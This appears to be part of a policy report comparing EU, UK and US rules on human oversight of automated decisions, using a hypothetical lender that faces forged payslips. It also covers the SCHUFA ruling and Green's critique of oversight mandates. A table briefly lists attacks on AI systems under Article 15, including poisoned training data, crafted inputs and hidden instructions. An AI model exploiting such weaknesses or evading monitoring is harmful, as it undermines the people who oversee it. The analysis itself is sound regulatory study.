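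Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, welfare benefits and credit scoring. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

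If our online lender operated in the EU, its rule would count as high-risk because it assesses whether people are creditworthy. But Annex III makes an exception for software that detects financial fraud, so these duties would not apply to the tool that flags forged payslips.

The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect and moved them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, lists the delays as 16 and 12 months respectively. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the wording of the articles on human oversight, robustness and deployers' duties.

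If a system is on the market before the new date, the high-risk duties apply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the lender launches its rule in November 2027, it could keep using the rule without these duties, but a redesign to stop a new kind of forgery might trigger them. That gives the lender a reason to leave a known weakness unfixed. Routine retraining may not count as a significant change, but the amending law does not settle this.

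### What overseers must be able to do

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Our lender is both, since it built its own rule. Article 14 tells providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

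- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention manipulation or require that overseers have information the system lacks. Watching for anomalies would help a lender's reviewers notice a sudden surge of similar stated incomes, but a well-forged payslip looks normal. The reviewers would still approve it, even if the lender gave them a clear display, an override button and a warning about automation bias.

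Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that names a cognitive bias, but they doubt that the Act's provision on automation bias will achieve much. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias arises at the deployer, where motivation and the organisation of work also contribute to it. An authority would also struggle to prove that bias had occurred, because for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Planted files would reduce this problem for the lender. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias.

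The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Deployers must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. A forged payslip can meet this requirement because false data can still be relevant.

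If a deployer has reason to think that normal use of a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Identity theft might meet this test, but forgeries that cost only the lender money probably would not. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, so what a bank must do depends largely on those rules.

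Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The lender waits a year to see who defaults, so if it kept the logs for only six months, it would delete the record of how it made a loan before learning that the loan was bad.

### Where manipulation comes in

Of the articles on oversight, robustness, deployers and monitoring after sale, only Article 15 names any form of manipulation. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err. On a plain reading, this covers the types of manipulation described earlier unevenly:

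| Type | Does Article 15 cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Changed conduct | Probably not, since the applicant reports real facts |
| Fabricated evidence | Unclear: a forged payslip is meant to cause a mistake, but applicants are allowed to submit payslips |
| Crafted inputs | Yes, by name |
| Corrupted training data | Yes, by name |
| Corrupted user reports | Unclear, if the reports affect decisions but not training |
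| Hidden instructions | Probably, as inputs designed to cause a mistake |
| Insider changes | Unclear: an employee may be neither unauthorised nor a third party |

A court could read the words more broadly, but the examples come from computer security, where the attacker is an outsider. An applicant who games a lender's score is a poor match for those examples.

Article 15 also requires resilience to errors and faults, including those that arise when people interact with the system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes this robustness, which deals with changes in the data, from resistance to deliberate attack. Gaming can look like either a change in the data or an attack. When applicants adapt to a lender's rule, the lender sees its data change and may treat this as ordinary drift.

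The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to keep checking a system after its release. They must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, to see whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include resistance to attack, so this duty covers manipulation indirectly. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives particular weight to the monitoring of systems that keep learning after release.

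But Article 72 doesn't say how many cases to check or whether to draw them at random. A provider might decide that a monthly stability index is enough, even though the index did not detect the pile-up above the lender's cut-off. The Commission was originally going to impose a standard template for monitoring plans, but it will now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The amending law did not postpone Article 72, but the article can have little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems and their requirements apply.

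Annex III of the AI Act does not list content moderation. The EU regulates large platforms through the Digital Services Act, which is more explicit about manipulation. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess how intentional manipulation of their services, including fake accounts and automated exploitation, affects the risks those services create. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, so a platform can't leave these decisions entirely to software. But it could comply without having a person read every complaint in full, because staff only have to supervise the decisions.

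### When a score is a decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A firm can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on contract or consent, the person may contest the decision, put their case and have a human intervene.

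Until December 2023, it was unclear how this applied to a company that produces scores for other firms. The EU's Court of Justice then ruled on the question in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

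The Court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe one for a decision it hadn't made and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

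A credit bureau therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because a bank clerk signs the refusal. But the Court did not say how often a clerk must decide against the score before the bank no longer draws strongly on it.

In February 2025 the Court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision (C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria). The company does not have to disclose the formula, and a court or regulator can weigh its trade secrets against the person's rights. The ruling limits how far a lender can keep its rule secret to prevent gaming. Full disclosure made gaming easier in the Kenyan experiment, but an explanation that leaves out the weights would presumably be less useful for gaming.

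In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a firm could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

Article 22 does little to expose manipulation, because a forger who gets a loan has no reason to contest the decision. Requests for review also take staff time from other checks. If 5% of the 30,000 people our lender refuses each month asked for a review, at 20 minutes a file, the reviews would take 500 hours. After those reviews and signing off the large loans, the team would have only 140 hours left for everything else, including a random audit that takes 250 hours.

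### The UK and US rules

The UK kept Article 22 after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with the looser Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now fully automate significant decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, not just under Article 22's three exceptions. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

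After the decision, the organisation must tell people about it, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The new law defines a solely automated decision more clearly than Article 22 did, as one made with no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can specify what counts as meaningful. These rules do not require a lender to check the loans it approves.

In the US, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office (M-25-21) set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, train the people who operate it, monitor it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using any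 system that fell short unless a senior official granted a waiver.

The memo's monitoring duty is better suited to detecting manipulation than the British safeguards are, because agencies must look for unforeseen circumstances and for changes in the data or the setting after deployment. However, the duty does not apply to private lenders or platforms, or to national security systems. A new administration could replace the memo without new legislation.

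### How the EU regulates trading algorithms

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading show how much more specific a monitoring duty can be. Software at an investment firm can send thousands of orders before anyone could approve one, so the rules concentrate on watching and stopping it. The basic duty is in Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and Delegated Regulation 2017/589 fills in the details:

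| Provision | What the firm must do |
| --- | --- |
| Article 12 | Be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all trading venues |
| Article 13 | Run automated surveillance of all its orders and transactions for signs of market manipulation, and review it at least once a year, including its false alarms and misses |
| Article 16 | Have both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk-control function monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event |

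A companion rule, Article 3 of Delegated Regulation 2016/957, requires "an appropriate level of human analysis" in detecting market abuse. Software monitors every order and people assess what it finds. The evidence on reviewers and automated monitors supports a similar division of labour.

The comparison is limited because Article 13 is mainly about manipulation by the firm itself or its clients. In spoofing, for example, a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders they plan to cancel. The lender's equivalent would be a duty to watch its own staff and brokers. Trading firms also handle similar data at similar speeds, so one rule can set a five-second limit for all of them. No single number would suit everything the AI Act covers, from exam marking to border control. But a rule for lenders alone could set a minimum size for random audits and require an annual test with planted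 forgeries.

Specific rules don't guarantee good monitoring. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created a $444 billion order and dismissed a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. UK regulators, whose rules derive from the EU's, fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024. They found, among other failings, that the people monitoring trades in real time had been too slow to escalate alerts.

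### Green's case against requiring oversight

Most of these laws assume that people can do the overseeing. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, tested that assumption against 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. He found three approaches and objected to each:

| Approach | Policies | Example | Objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
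| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR, Article 22 | A token human is enough to avoid the rule |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People often override the algorithm when it is right |
| Require "meaningful" oversight | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody defines it, and explanations and training don't reliably help |

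Green's second criticism is that such policies make bad tools look acceptable. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose the tool, even though the investigators could have been more careful. He argues that if an agency wouldn't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

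He also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing but said the score must not determine the sentence, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because it would have been the same without the score. He argues that judges have no reason to consult a score that may never change a sentence.

The AI Act now has a rule relevant to the Detroit case. When software identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement on the grounds that two checks are disproportionate.

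#### What Green would do instead

Green wants to put the burden of proof on the agency, in two stages. He does not want algorithms to decide alone. First, the agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software is. For the rest, the case for using an algorithm is strongest when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would have to show by experiment that people can provide it, ideally testing lay participants first and then the staff who will do the work.

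In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the plan before the agency can use the algorithm. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Our lender could adopt the first stage without any new law by testing its six reviewers with planted files before relying on them. This is a better test than asking whether reviewers have an override button. But planted files can't cover new tricks, so the monitoring that Green also demands of agencies after adoption matters more for catching manipulation than the initial approval does.

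#### Replies and limits

EU regulators and scholars accept much of this criticism but draw a milder conclusion. The EDPS agrees that adding a person does not by itself improve decisions. It cites England's exam regulator, whose algorithm in 2020 gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. The EDPS says that when staff rely heavily on a system's advice, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone and build effective oversight on that basis.

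Johann Laux comes closer to Green's position in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions that expect this, as democracies do with officials. In this view, reviewers should be checked because they may be unreliable, which is also the purpose of planted files.

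Green doubts that better design will fix oversight, because organisations usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. This objection is strong when the staff and the algorithm have the same information, but weaker when the reviewer has outside information, as in the experiments with radiologists and patent searchers. Green also defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so his critique does not cover random audits or the monitoring of totals.

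The SCHUFA ruling came after his article and partly closes the loophole he found in Article 22. Token signatures are now less useful for avoiding the law, but the ruling doesn't improve the signer's ability to spot mistakes.

Manipulation also complicates Green's proposal. He wants agencies to open an algorithm's source code, training data and development process to scrutiny so that outsiders can judge whether it deserves trust. But a welfare agency that published all this would also show applicants which answers raise their scores. It could instead give the details to independent examiners and publish only their findings, but the public would then have to approve a system it could not fully inspect.
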